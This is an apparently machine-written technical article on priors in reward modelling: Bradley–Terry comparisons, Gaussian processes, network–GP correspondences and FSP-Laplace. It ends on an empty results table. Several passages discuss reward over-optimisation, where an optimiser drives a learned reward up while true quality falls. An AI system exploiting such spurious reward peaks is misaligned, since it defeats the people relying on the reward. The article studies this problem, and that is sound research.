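# Function-space priors in reward modelling and value learning

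## Reward models, priors and Gaussian processes

A reward function gives each state, action or response a number for how good it is. A reward model is a reward function learned from data about people. Engineers use it to train another system or select its behaviour, and chatbots are the best-known example. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic method into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Reward models are also used in robotics, and they are one approach to value learning, the general problem of inferring what people want from their actions and choices.

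Any limited set of human choices fits many reward functions. A prior is a probability distribution that a modeller specifies before seeing the data. A function-space prior is a distribution directly over functions, and it makes some reward functions more plausible than others, such as smooth ones or those that ignore how an answer is worded. A weight-space prior covers a model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, so it only indirectly determines which functions are plausible. The standard function-space prior is the Gaussian process.

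### Demonstrations and comparisons

Some reward models are learned through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the behaviour was optimal and worked out the set of all reward functions that would make it optimal.

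A robot could also copy the demonstrator directly, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls behaviour cloning. The usual argument for inferring a reward instead is that a reward describes the behaviour more compactly and carries over to new situations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, where engineers infer a cost or reward function from expert drivers and use it to guide the car in surroundings the demonstrations never covered.

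Other reward models come from asking. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns these picks into numbers by assuming that the log-odds of preferring item $i$ to item $j$ equal the difference of their rewards, $r_i - r_j$. Written as a probability:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two options have equal rewards, the judge has a 50% chance of picking either one. The chance of picking the option with the higher reward is about 73% when the difference is 1 and about 88% when it is 2. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the difference by a noise scale $\beta$. A large $\beta$ describes a careless or undecided judge whose picks depend only weakly on the rewards.

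Training fits a reward model $r$ to comparisons by lowering the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over the dataset. For text, $r$ is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Lambert remarks that reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning are the same problem at a high level, though their methods differ so much that people often treat them as separate fields. Both have the problem described next.

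### Why a prior is unavoidable

Some of the ambiguity in the rewards comes from the Bradley–Terry model itself, because adding the same number to every reward changes none of its probabilities. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this number can differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt.

Demonstrations constrain the reward even less. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes. More demonstrations may not help, because Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They find that when the demonstrator's behaviour is partly random in a known way, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments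 determine that reward up to a constant.

Adding a constant to a reward function is harmless because it changes no ranking. Ambiguity is harmful when functions agree on the data but disagree elsewhere. Suppose that in every comparison the better answer was also the longer one. A reward for helpfulness and a reward for length would then fit the data equally well, but only the length reward would score a long, useless answer highly.

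Bayes' rule shows exactly how little the data can do here. The posterior is the distribution over functions after taking the data into account, and it is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under each function: $p(f \mid D) \propto p(D \mid f)\,p(f)$. If two functions $f$ and $g$ make the data equally probable, that factor cancels:

$$\frac{p(f \mid D)}{p(g \mid D)} = \frac{p(f)}{p(g)}$$

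Whatever odds the modeller gave helpfulness over length at the start are the odds at the end.

Training a reward model involves an implicit prior even when the engineer never writes one down. Many functions fit the training data, and the architecture, the pretraining and even the random seed help determine which one training returns. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. On held-out summarisation comparisons, the models with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so this standard test barely distinguished them. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 candidate answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

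Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, later trained ten reward models on the same data with identical settings and got widely varying scores for a single answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread could come from the harmless constant, because a raw score for one answer includes it. The best-of-16 result is harder to attribute to the constant, because choosing among answers to one prompt depends only on the differences between their scores.

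All this matters more when people act on the scores. Over-optimisation means pushing a learned reward so high that the true quality it stands for falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured this pattern. An optimiser looks for the highest-scoring inputs, so it tends to find ones where the learned function is too high by accident. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports that neural reward models produce these spurious peaks away from their training data. The score for such inputs comes mostly from the prior, or from whatever took its place.

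Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the system's score does improve, but the score was the wrong target. A prior can therefore help only with the part of the error that comes from too few comparisons. If the judges consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, a well-chosen prior will help the reward model learn that preference accurately.

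### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. For a reward function, this means the prior over the rewards of any finite set of answers is a multivariate normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel fully specify the prior. The mean function $m(x)$ gives the expected reward at each input before any data, and modellers usually set it to zero. The kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the prior covariance between the rewards at two inputs, which controls how much learning about one changes the estimate of the other.

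The most popular kernel is the squared exponential:

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the reward at any single input. The lengthscale $\ell$ is the distance over which function values stay strongly correlated.

Now suppose someone observes rewards $\mathbf{y}$ at inputs $X$, each with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Write $K$ for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ for the vector of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and the observed ones. With a mean function of zero, the posterior is again a Gaussian process, and Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, give its mean and variance at $x_*$:

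$$\mu(x_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_*$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed rewards. The variance is the prior variance minus whatever the observations have explained.

For example, with $s^2 = 1$, $\ell = 1$ and a single noise-free reward of 1 at $x = 0$, $K$ equals 1 and the formulas reduce to $\mu(x) = e^{-x^2/2}$ and $v(x) = 1 - e^{-x^2}$. The table also includes results for the same observation with a lengthscale of 3.

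| Input | Mean, $\ell = 1$ | Variance, $\ell = 1$ | Mean, $\ell = 3$ | Variance, $\ell = 3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x = 1$ | 0.607 | 0.632 | 0.946 | 0.105 |
| $x = 3$ | 0.011 | 0.9999 | 0.607 | 0.632 |

With the shorter lengthscale, the estimate at $x = 1$ moves towards the observed reward but remains uncertain. Its variance of 0.632 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8, which leaves roughly a 22% chance that the reward there is negative. At $x = 3$ the observation has almost no effect, so the posterior is nearly the same as the prior. This growing variance is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more.

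Both halves of the table use the same single data point. At $x = 3$, one modeller concludes that the reward is probably well above zero, while the other concludes that the data point is uninformative there. They disagree only because they assume different values of $\ell$.

Far from the data, the posterior mean returns to the prior mean, so the prior mean determines the predicted reward for unfamiliar inputs. If most observed rewards are negative and the prior mean is zero, the model predicts higher rewards for unexplored inputs than for nearly everything already tried. This is a problem if an optimiser will search the model for high rewards. If the kernel settings are fixed, the posterior variance does not depend on the observed rewards $\mathbf{y}$. A surprising observation then leaves the error bars exactly as wide as an expected one would, and the variance is only as reliable as the kernel.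 Modellers commonly let the data change these settings by choosing the ones that make the observed data most probable.

A toy problem shows why it is useful to know the variance of a reward estimate. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three options with noisy reward estimates. A strategy that ignored the noise was 39% of the time worse than choosing uniformly at random, compared with 0.15% for a strategy that discounted uncertain estimates. However, the second strategy used the true noise levels, which a real reward model has to estimate.

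The closed-form posterior requires direct observations of rewards with Gaussian noise, but people mostly supply choices or behaviour. When a Bradley–Terry model links the rewards to these data, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, so modellers approximate it or sample from it. The kernel's role does not change.

### What "smooth" means

With the squared-exponential kernel, smoothness means that nearby inputs very probably have similar rewards. The prior correlation between the rewards of two inputs is 0.88 when they are half a lengthscale apart, 0.61 at one lengthscale and 0.14 at two. Functions drawn from this prior have no jumps or kinks, so it suits a preference about room temperature better than the reward for a robot near the edge of a table, where moving one more centimetre can change the reward abruptly.

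Which inputs count as "nearby" depends on how the modeller chose to describe them. Benavoli and Azzimonti use the example of Alice, who prefers a different temperature at home for exercising, working and relaxing. As a function of temperature alone, her utility has three peaks between 10 and 25 degrees, and a lengthscale of ten degrees would blur them together. If the modeller adds her current activity as a second input, her utility can have one gentle peak for each activity, which makes the reward function smoother without any change in her preferences.

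Text makes the choice harder because sentences have no natural distance between them. "Take this pill with alcohol" and "Never take this pill with alcohol" share almost all their words, so a distance based on shared words puts them close together, and a smooth reward function gives them similar scores. A modeller who wants very different scores needs a representation that places the sentences far apart, and much of the prior then lies in the choice of representation.

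The spacing of utility values is also a choice. Benavoli and Azzimonti stress that a utility function used only for ranking is ordinal, so it represents the same preferences after any increasing transformation. Such a transformation can make a gentle slope steep. The Bradley–Terry model removes most of this freedom because differences in reward determine the log-odds of a preference. It leaves only the additive constant and, if the noise scale $\beta$ is unknown, the unit of reward undetermined.

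When inputs have several coordinates, each can have its own lengthscale. If a coordinate's lengthscale is very large, the function hardly varies along that coordinate. In the limit, the reward does not depend on the coordinate at all. This is a simple case of invariance, which means that a function's value does not change under a stated transformation of its input.

### Where to put the assumptions

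People who accept everything so far still disagree about where the assumptions should go.

Some researchers put a Gaussian process prior on the reward function. Benavoli and Azzimonti argue that this approach allows a nonlinear utility without committing to a network, can work with small datasets because it needs few settings, and estimates its own uncertainty. Another argument is that the prior is easier to interpret, since a modeller can have a view about how quickly a reward should vary but rarely has one about an individual network weight. Wilson (2026) makes a strong version of this point in the lecture *Gaussian Processes*: "The parameters in isolation are completely divorced from the statistical properties of a model."

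Others would keep the prior on the network's weights. Reward models used for text are already networks, and their pretrained weights encode a great deal about language that no off-the-shelf kernel contains. Exact Gaussian processes are also slow, because their running time grows with the cube of the number of data points. The largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues has 300,000 comparisons between separate pairs of responses, which means up to 600,000 responses and a kernel matrix with up to 360 billion entries. Approximations greatly reduce the computation, so this objection is a practical one. The two kinds of prior are also less distinct than they sound, since every prior on weights implies some prior on functions.

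A third group considers smoothness too vague to be of much use and prefers to build in invariance. Modellers often know something more definite, such as that rewording an answer without changing its meaning should leave its reward unchanged. Relying on a model to learn this from data is risky. Eisenstein and colleagues found that all the reward models in an ensemble shared some faults, such as favouring formulaic answers, so combining their scores did not remove those faults. The objection to building in invariance is that someone has to specify which changes are irrelevant, and wording sometimes matters.

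The remaining position is that no generic prior is enough. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Leike and colleagues, states that an observer can identify a reward if the human is fully rational and the observer can design the tasks, and that the rationality assumption can be relaxed somewhat. But it describes inferring a reward from behaviour as impossible in full generality. For example, a person who eats cake while on a diet may value the cake more than the diet, or may have slipped, and both explanations predict the same behaviour. Assuming that the reward is smooth or invariant to wording doesn't help a modeller choose between them. That requires assumptions about how people's wants lead to their actions, which a prior over reward functions alone does not contain.

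## How priors on weights and priors on functions correspond

A prior on weights implies a prior on functions because each draw of the weights defines a function. When the model is linear in its weights, the implied prior is exactly a Gaussian process, and a line of algebra gives its kernel. Neural networks match a Gaussian process only in the limit of infinite width. The reverse problem, giving a finite network a Gaussian process prior that the modeller has chosen, is harder, and researchers have tried several methods.

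### Models that are linear in their weights

Suppose a model describes each input $x$ by a list of features $\phi(x)$ and computes the reward as a weighted sum, $f(x) = \phi(x)^\top w$. The weights have the prior $w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$. The rewards of any finite set of inputs are then linear combinations of jointly Gaussian weights, so they are jointly Gaussian too, which makes the reward function a Gaussian process. The mean is zero, and the covariance between two rewards is

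$$k(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x)^\top w\, w^\top \phi(x')\right] = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x')$$

A simple example is the straight line $f(x) = w_0 + w_1 x$, whose two weights are independent, each with prior variance 1. The features are $1$ and $x$, so the kernel is $1 + xx'$. Someone observes a reward of 2 at $x = 1$, with noise variance 1, and wants to predict the reward at $x = 2$.

The function-space route needs only the kernel values $k(1,1) = 2$, $k(2,1) = 3$ and $k(2,2) = 5$. Putting them into the Gaussian process formulas gives

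$$\mu(2) = \frac{3}{2 + 1} \times 2 = 2, \qquad v(2) = 5 - \frac{3^2}{2 + 1} = 2$$

The weight-space route finds the posterior over $w_0$ and $w_1$ first. Its covariance is

$$\left(\Sigma^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\phi(1)\,\phi(1)^\top\right)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its mean is $\tfrac{2}{3}$ for both weights. The prediction at $x = 2$ is $\tfrac{2}{3} + 2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$. Its variance is $\tfrac{2}{3} + 4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} - 4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$, as before.

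The two posteriors give the same distribution over functions whenever the kernel comes from the weight prior in this way. *On learning functions over biological sequence space* (Petti, Martí-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) sets out both posteriors and this standard result. The choice between the routes therefore depends on how much computation each needs. The weight-space route inverts a matrix with one row per weight, and the function-space route inverts one with one row per observation.

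The two posteriors over functions also coincide when the data are human choices instead of observed rewards, because under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of a choice depends on the weights only through the rewards they produce. This applies to a text reward model whose engineers freeze the language model and train only the final layer, with the language model's final internal state as the features. If the final layer's weights are independent with equal variance under the prior, the kernel is proportional to the inner product of two answers' internal states.

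The straight line also shows how much the kernel matters far from the data. After a single observed reward of 2, its posterior mean is $\tfrac{2}{3}(1 + x)$, so at $x = 10$ it predicts a reward of 7.3, with a standard deviation of 7.8. With a squared-exponential kernel, the prediction would have returned to the prior mean well before $x = 10$. A linear reward model continues the trend indefinitely, so an optimiser that maximises only the predicted reward will keep increasing $x$.

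### From a kernel back to weights

The correspondence also runs from functions to weights. A continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set of inputs has eigenfunctions $e_i$. Averaging the kernel against an eigenfunction returns the same function multiplied by a number $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue, and the kernel is a sum over these pieces:

$$k(x, x') = \sum_i \lambda_i\, e_i(x)\, e_i(x')$$

The eigenfunctions can therefore serve as features. A zero-mean Gaussian process with this kernel is equivalent to the linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i e_i(x)$ with independent weights $w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda_i)$.

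With only two inputs, one lengthscale apart, the squared-exponential kernel gives each reward a variance of 1 and the pair a correlation of 0.61. One eigenfunction has the same value at both inputs and an eigenvalue of 1.61, while the other has opposite values and an eigenvalue of 0.39. So a smooth prior is a weight prior with a large variance on what the two rewards share and a small variance on how they differ. Comparisons between these two inputs depend only on the difference in reward, which has a standard deviation of 0.89. A difference of one standard deviation corresponds to choosing the better option 71% of the time.

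With more inputs, slowly varying eigenfunctions still get large variances and rapidly varying ones get tiny variances. The squared-exponential kernel on an interval has infinitely many eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues, so no finite list of weights reproduces it exactly. When the set of possible inputs is finite, a finite list is enough, and Petti and colleagues show how to construct a suitable weight prior for any Gaussian prior on functions.

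Ridge regression is the same idea without the probabilities. It chooses weights by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on their size:

$$\min_w \; \sum_i \left(y_i - \phi(x_i)^\top w\right)^2 + \sigma^2\, w^\top \Sigma^{-1} w$$

The answer is the posterior mean. In the straight-line example, minimising $(2 - w_0 - w_1)^2 + w_0^2 + w_1^2$ gives $w_0 = w_1 = \tfrac{2}{3}$ again. Kernel ridge regression writes the penalty in terms of the function. If $f$ has coefficient $c_i$ on eigenfunction $e_i$, the penalty is $\sigma^2 \lVert f \rVert_k^2$, where

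$$\lVert f \rVert_k^2 = \sum_i \frac{c_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

This quantity is the squared kernel norm. Dividing by $\lambda_i$ makes rapid variation expensive, because those eigenvalues are small.

Weight decay, a routine penalty on the squared size of a model's weights, is equivalent to a Gaussian process prior on functions when the model is linear. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss plus this penalty gives the most probable function under the posterior. It does not give the posterior variance, so the engineer gets a single function with no error bars.

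### Infinitely wide networks

A neural network is not linear in all its weights. It does have a linear final layer, however, and Radford Neal used this in his 1995 doctoral thesis to establish the first correspondence between neural networks and Gaussian processes. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\, h(u_j^\top x + a_j)$$

Here $h$ is a fixed nonlinear function, $u_j$ and $a_j$ are the weights and bias going into unit $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight coming out of it. Give all of them independent Gaussian priors with mean zero, with variance $\sigma_b^2$ for $b$ and $\sigma_v^2 / H$ for each $v_j$. The output is then a sum of many independent contributions with the same distribution, none of which dominates. By the central limit theorem the sum becomes Gaussian as $H$ grows, and the same argument works for the outputs at several inputs jointly.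 The network's prior therefore converges to a Gaussian process with kernel

$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_v^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[h(u^\top x + a)\, h(u^\top x' + a)\right]$$

Dividing the variance by $H$ keeps the total finite. Without that step, adding units would make the rewards larger and larger.

Deep networks need one more argument. If the activations of one layer are fixed, the inputs to each unit of the next layer are weighted sums with Gaussian weights, so they are Gaussian. Their covariance depends on the previous layer only through the average, over its units, of the product of the activations for $x$ and $x'$. As the layer widens, this average settles on its expected value and stops being random. The kernel of each layer then follows from the kernel of the layer before it:

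$$K^{(l+1)}(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}_{(p, q) \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, K^{(l)})}\left[h(p)\, h(q)\right]$$

The pair $(p, q)$ has the covariance that $K^{(l)}$ gives to $x$ and $x'$. The expectation has a closed form for several common nonlinearities, and otherwise the two-dimensional integral can be computed numerically. Later work extended the result to convolutional and recurrent networks, and to transformers as the number of attention heads goes to infinity.

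The recursion shows what a weight prior implies about functions. One example is a network with zero biases that uses the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its $\sigma_w^2$ is 2, a common choice that keeps the variance the same from layer to layer. Two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. Under the ten-layer prior, two quite different inputs therefore probably have similar rewards, even though the engineer may have chosen the depth for an unrelated reason. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024) warn in *FSP-LAPLACE* that people commonly regard independent Gaussian weights with equal variances as an uninformative prior, although this prior encodes incorrect beliefs and has known pathologies in deep networks.

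### The kernel that describes training

The limiting kernel above describes a network before it has seen any data. A different one, the neural tangent kernel, describes how gradient descent changes the network's outputs. It is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at two inputs:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x)^\top\, \nabla_w f(x')$$

Suppose the loss is half the squared error summed over the training data. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of this loss. For very small steps, the chain rule gives the resulting change in the output at any input $x$:

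$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)$$

The error on each training input $x_i$ moves the prediction at $x$ in proportion to $\Theta(x, x_i)$. In an ordinary network, $\Theta$ changes as the weights change. In the infinite-width limit, with suitable scaling, $\Theta$ stays constant throughout training, and gradient descent becomes a form of kernel regression with $\Theta$ as the kernel.

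The straight-line model shows that the two kernels can differ. Its gradients are $1$ and $x$, so its tangent kernel is $\Theta(x, x') = 1 + xx'$ whatever the prior variances are. If a modeller raises the prior variance of the slope to 100, the prior's kernel becomes $1 + 100xx'$, but the tangent kernel does not change. The prior affects gradient descent only through the random starting point.

This matters for ensembles of reward models, such as those that Eisenstein and colleagues trained from different seeds. When many very wide networks are trained from independent random starts, their predictions at a new input are approximately Gaussian, but the spread of those predictions generally does not equal the posterior variance under the prior from which the starting weights were drawn. One exception is when only the final layer is trained and the observations have no noise. Disagreement within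 an ensemble can still be a useful warning, but it measures how training runs differ, and calling it epistemic uncertainty requires further argument.

### Where the match fails

Real networks have layers of finite width. For fixed hidden activations, the output is still Gaussian, but the activations are random, so the kernel is too. The prior on functions is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes, which is usually not a Gaussian process itself.

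Two priors can have the same covariance kernel and still be different distributions over functions. Let $f(x) = uvx$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent and have standard normal priors. The covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ is $xx'$, the same as for the one-weight model $f(x) = wx$ with a standard normal prior on $w$. But the slope $uv$ is within 0.1 of zero about 22% of the time, compared with 8% for $w$, and very steep slopes are also more common.

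A second problem, also visible in this model, is that many weight settings compute the same function. The weights $u = 1$, $v = 2$ and the weights $u = v = \sqrt{2}$ both produce a slope of 2, but the Gaussian prior gives a penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + v^2)$ of 2.5 to the first pair and 2 to the second. The smallest penalty for a slope $s$ is $|s|$, whereas in the one-weight model it is $s^2/2$. Splitting one weight into two therefore changed the assumption about the reward function, although each weight kept the same prior. Larger networks have many such equivalences. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, as does doubling the weights into a rectifier unit while halving the weights out of it.

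The most serious gap for reward models is that the infinite-width kernel is fixed in advance. The two sentences about pills and alcohol in the previous section differ only in the word "never". Comparisons could teach an infinitely wide network to give them different rewards, but its kernel would stay the same, so the network could not learn a representation that separates warnings from recommendations in general. Finite networks do change their internal features during training, and a Gaussian process that matches only the architecture omits whatever they learned in pretraining.

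### One weight penalty doing two jobs

Petti and colleagues study linear models in which many weight settings compute the same function, a case where they can work out everything exactly. The models map DNA, RNA or protein sequences to a measured property, such as how strongly a protein binds. Each model gives a weight to every possible subsequence, including those with gaps, and adds up the weights of the subsequences that a sequence contains. There are 256 possible DNA sequences of length 4 but 625 weights, so the data can never determine the weights uniquely.

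These results hold for any finite set of categorical features, so a reward example can illustrate them. Suppose every answer is either polite or blunt. A polite answer has reward $w_0 + w_P$, and a blunt answer has reward $w_0 + w_B$. Adding 1 to $w_0$ and subtracting 1 from both $w_P$ and $w_B$ leaves both rewards unchanged.

Now train the model with the ordinary penalty $w_0^2 + w_P^2 + w_B^2$. This penalty sets a prior on the reward function: each reward has variance 2, and their correlation is 0.5 because both include $w_0$. It also chooses among equivalent weights, since the penalty is smallest when $w_0 = w_P + w_B$. Physicists and biologists call such a rule a gauge. Other rules describe the same rewards with quite different weights. If the learned rewards are 3 for polite answers and 1 for blunt ones, the weights could be any of these:

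| Rule | $w_0$ | $w_P$ | $w_B$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest sum of squares | 1.33 | 1.67 | −0.33 |
| Style weights add up to zero | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Blunt answers are the reference | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The same reward function can give politeness a weight of 1.67, 1 or 2, so the weight alone is not a reliable measure of the value of politeness. The difference between the two rewards is 2 in every row.

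Petti and colleagues prove that a modeller can make the two choices separately. Write $\Phi$ for the matrix that turns weights into function values, so that $f = \Phi w$, and let $K$ be the desired prior covariance of those values. For any $K$ and any linear rule about the weights, the following penalty matrix produces both:

$$\Lambda = \Phi^\top K^{-1} \Phi + B^\top B$$

The matrix $B$ satisfies $Bw = 0$ exactly when the weights obey the rule. The first term contributes $f^\top K^{-1} f$ to the penalty, and this contribution depends only on the function. The second term is zero when the weights obey the rule and otherwise pushes them towards obeying it. In the example, adding $(w_P + w_B)^2$ to the first term makes the style weights sum to zero without changing the learned rewards.

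Common penalties on weights also imply priors on functions. If the penalty is equally strong on every subsequence weight, the prior correlation between two sequences halves with each position at which they differ, so two DNA sequences that differ at three positions have a correlation of 0.125. If the penalty is instead four times stronger for each additional letter in a subsequence, the correlation is multiplied by 0.8 for each differing position, which gives 0.51 after three changes. The first prior therefore favours rugged functions, and the second favours fairly smooth ones.

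The coding of the inputs also affects the prior over rewards. Suppose an analyst codes blunt as 0 and polite as 1, fits $w_0 + w_1 x$ and penalises both weights equally. If each weight has prior variance 1, the reward has prior variance 1 for blunt answers and 2 for polite ones. This implies more uncertainty about polite answers, which few analysts who choose 0 and 1 intend. If the codes are −1 and +1, both variances are 2 and the two rewards are uncorrelated.

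Random draws from the posterior over weights generally don't obey the chosen rule, even though the best-fitting weights do, so the spread of the draws includes variation that has no effect on any reward. Petti and colleagues avoid this by converting the posterior over functions into weights that obey the rule. All weight priors that imply the same prior on functions then give the same error bars. Their mathematics covers only squared penalties, and they leave others, such as penalties on absolute size, to future work.

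### Giving a finite network a chosen prior

A network's weight prior has no setting for lengthscale. One solution is to adjust the weight prior until functions sampled from the network resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. Tran and colleagues did this in 2022 by minimising a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Another is to drop the weight prior and apply the Gaussian process to the network's outputs.

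Function-space variational inference takes this second approach. Ordinary variational inference approximates the posterior over weights with a simpler distribution $q$, usually a Gaussian. It chooses $q$ to fit the data well while staying close to the prior, and it measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$. The function-space version replaces the divergence between distributions over weights with one between distributions over functions:

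$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(Q \,\Vert\, P\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the distribution over functions that $q$ implies, and $P$ is the Gaussian process prior. Sun and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2019, but Cinquin and Bamler (2024) explain in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* that the divergence is infinite for most priors a modeller would want to use. A network with a finite number of weights can produce only a finite-dimensional family of functions. A Gaussian process with a kernel such as the squared exponential spreads its probability over infinitely many dimensions and gives that family probability zero, so the log ratio of the two distributions is infinite.

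The same thing happens in a plane. Let $P$ be a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, and let $Q$ be the same distribution squashed in one direction. The divergence is 1.8 when the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1 and 6.4 when it is 0.001. It grows without bound as $Q$ flattens into a line.

A computer evaluates the functions at finitely many inputs, which can hide an infinite divergence without removing it. Cinquin and Bamler attribute the instability of earlier methods to this problem. They found similar trouble even when the prior came from the network's own weights, because rounding errors made the two distributions occupy slightly different spaces. The true divergence in that case is finite.

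Their fix is a regularised divergence, which adds a small amount $\gamma$ to the variance of both distributions in every direction. In the plane, a $Q$ that has collapsed to a line now has a divergence from $P$ of 1.8 when $\gamma = 0.01$ and 4.1 when $\gamma = 0.0001$. As $\gamma$ shrinks, the regularised divergence approaches the ordinary one if the ordinary one is finite. For most Gaussian process priors the ordinary divergence is infinite, so the penalty depends on the choice of $\gamma$. In practice the method estimates the regularised divergence from a random sample of $M$ inputs, with an error bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. Cinquin and Bamler report that the trained networks take on the smoothness or periodicity of the chosen prior, and that their uncertainty estimates are competitive with those of other Bayesian networks.

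### FSP-Laplace

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues avoid the divergence with FSP-Laplace, which builds on the Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation trains a network to find the most probable weights and then fits a Gaussian around them. The curvature of the log posterior determines the Gaussian's width, so directions in which the fit worsens quickly get a small variance. Researchers have also applied this approximation to language-model reward models, with the prior on the weights. FSP-Laplace keeps the procedure but puts the prior on functions.

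The modeller first picks a mean function $m$ and a kernel $k$. Training then minimises the usual loss plus half the squared kernel norm of the difference between the network and $m$:

$$-\log p(D \mid w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_w - m \rVert_k^2$$

This is the kernel ridge penalty again, applied to a network. There is generally no formula for a network's kernel norm, so the method estimates it at a set of context points $C$, which are inputs where the network's output should respect the prior:

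$$\lVert f_w - m \rVert_k^2 \approx \left(f_w(C) - m(C)\right)^\top K(C, C)^{-1} \left(f_w(C) - m(C)\right)$$

The context points need no labels. The method draws a small new set at every training step, which limits computation while covering the input space over time. The estimate can fall below the true norm but never exceed it, because it misses variation in the function between the points.

After training has produced weights $w^*$, the method replaces the network by its linear approximation around them, $f(x, w^*) + J(x)(w - w^*)$, where $J(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The features of this linear model are gradients that the network has learned. The exact correspondence between weights and functions now applies, and with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ the inverse covariance of the weights is

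$$\Lambda = J(C)^\top K(C, C)^{-1} J(C) + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i J(x_i)^\top J(x_i)$$

The first term has the same form as the prior term in Petti and colleagues' penalty, with gradients as the features. For the straight-line model with context points at 0 and 1, it equals the identity matrix, the inverse of the original prior covariance. The second term comes from the data. The expression has no counterpart to the rule that selects among equivalent weights, so the method gives no variance to directions in weight space that the prior term leaves undetermined.

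This matrix has one row for each of the network's weights, so it is too big to store for a large network. The method therefore uses a low-rank approximation and never builds the full matrix. Inverting this approximation can produce a huge false variance, because rounding can turn an eigenvalue that should be zero into a tiny positive number. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, data can never increase the variance above its prior value, so the method discards the smallest eigenvalues until the posterior variance at every context point is no greater than the prior variance. The predicted variance at a new input is then $J(x)\,\Lambda^{+} J(x)^\top$, where $\Lambda^{+}$ is the resulting inverse.

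The theory behind the training objective is incomplete. Probability densities do not exist in an infinite-dimensional function space, so "the most probable function" needs another definition. Cinquin and colleagues define it by comparing the probabilities of ever smaller balls around different functions. They prove that their objective finds the most probable function for a relaxed problem, in which functions may differ slightly from those the network can represent. The result is still a conjecture for the original problem, which allows no such difference.

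They tested the method on two scientific problems for which good kernels already existed. One was predicting the monthly concentration of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, using data from 1974 to 2024 and a kernel that experts had designed for such data. The other was estimating ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from a few drifting buoys, with known physical properties of currents built into both the kernel and the network. The log-likelihood in the table measures how probable the test data were under each model. Higher is better, and confident mistakes lower it severely.

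| Method | CO₂ squared error | CO₂ log-likelihood | Currents squared error | Currents log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
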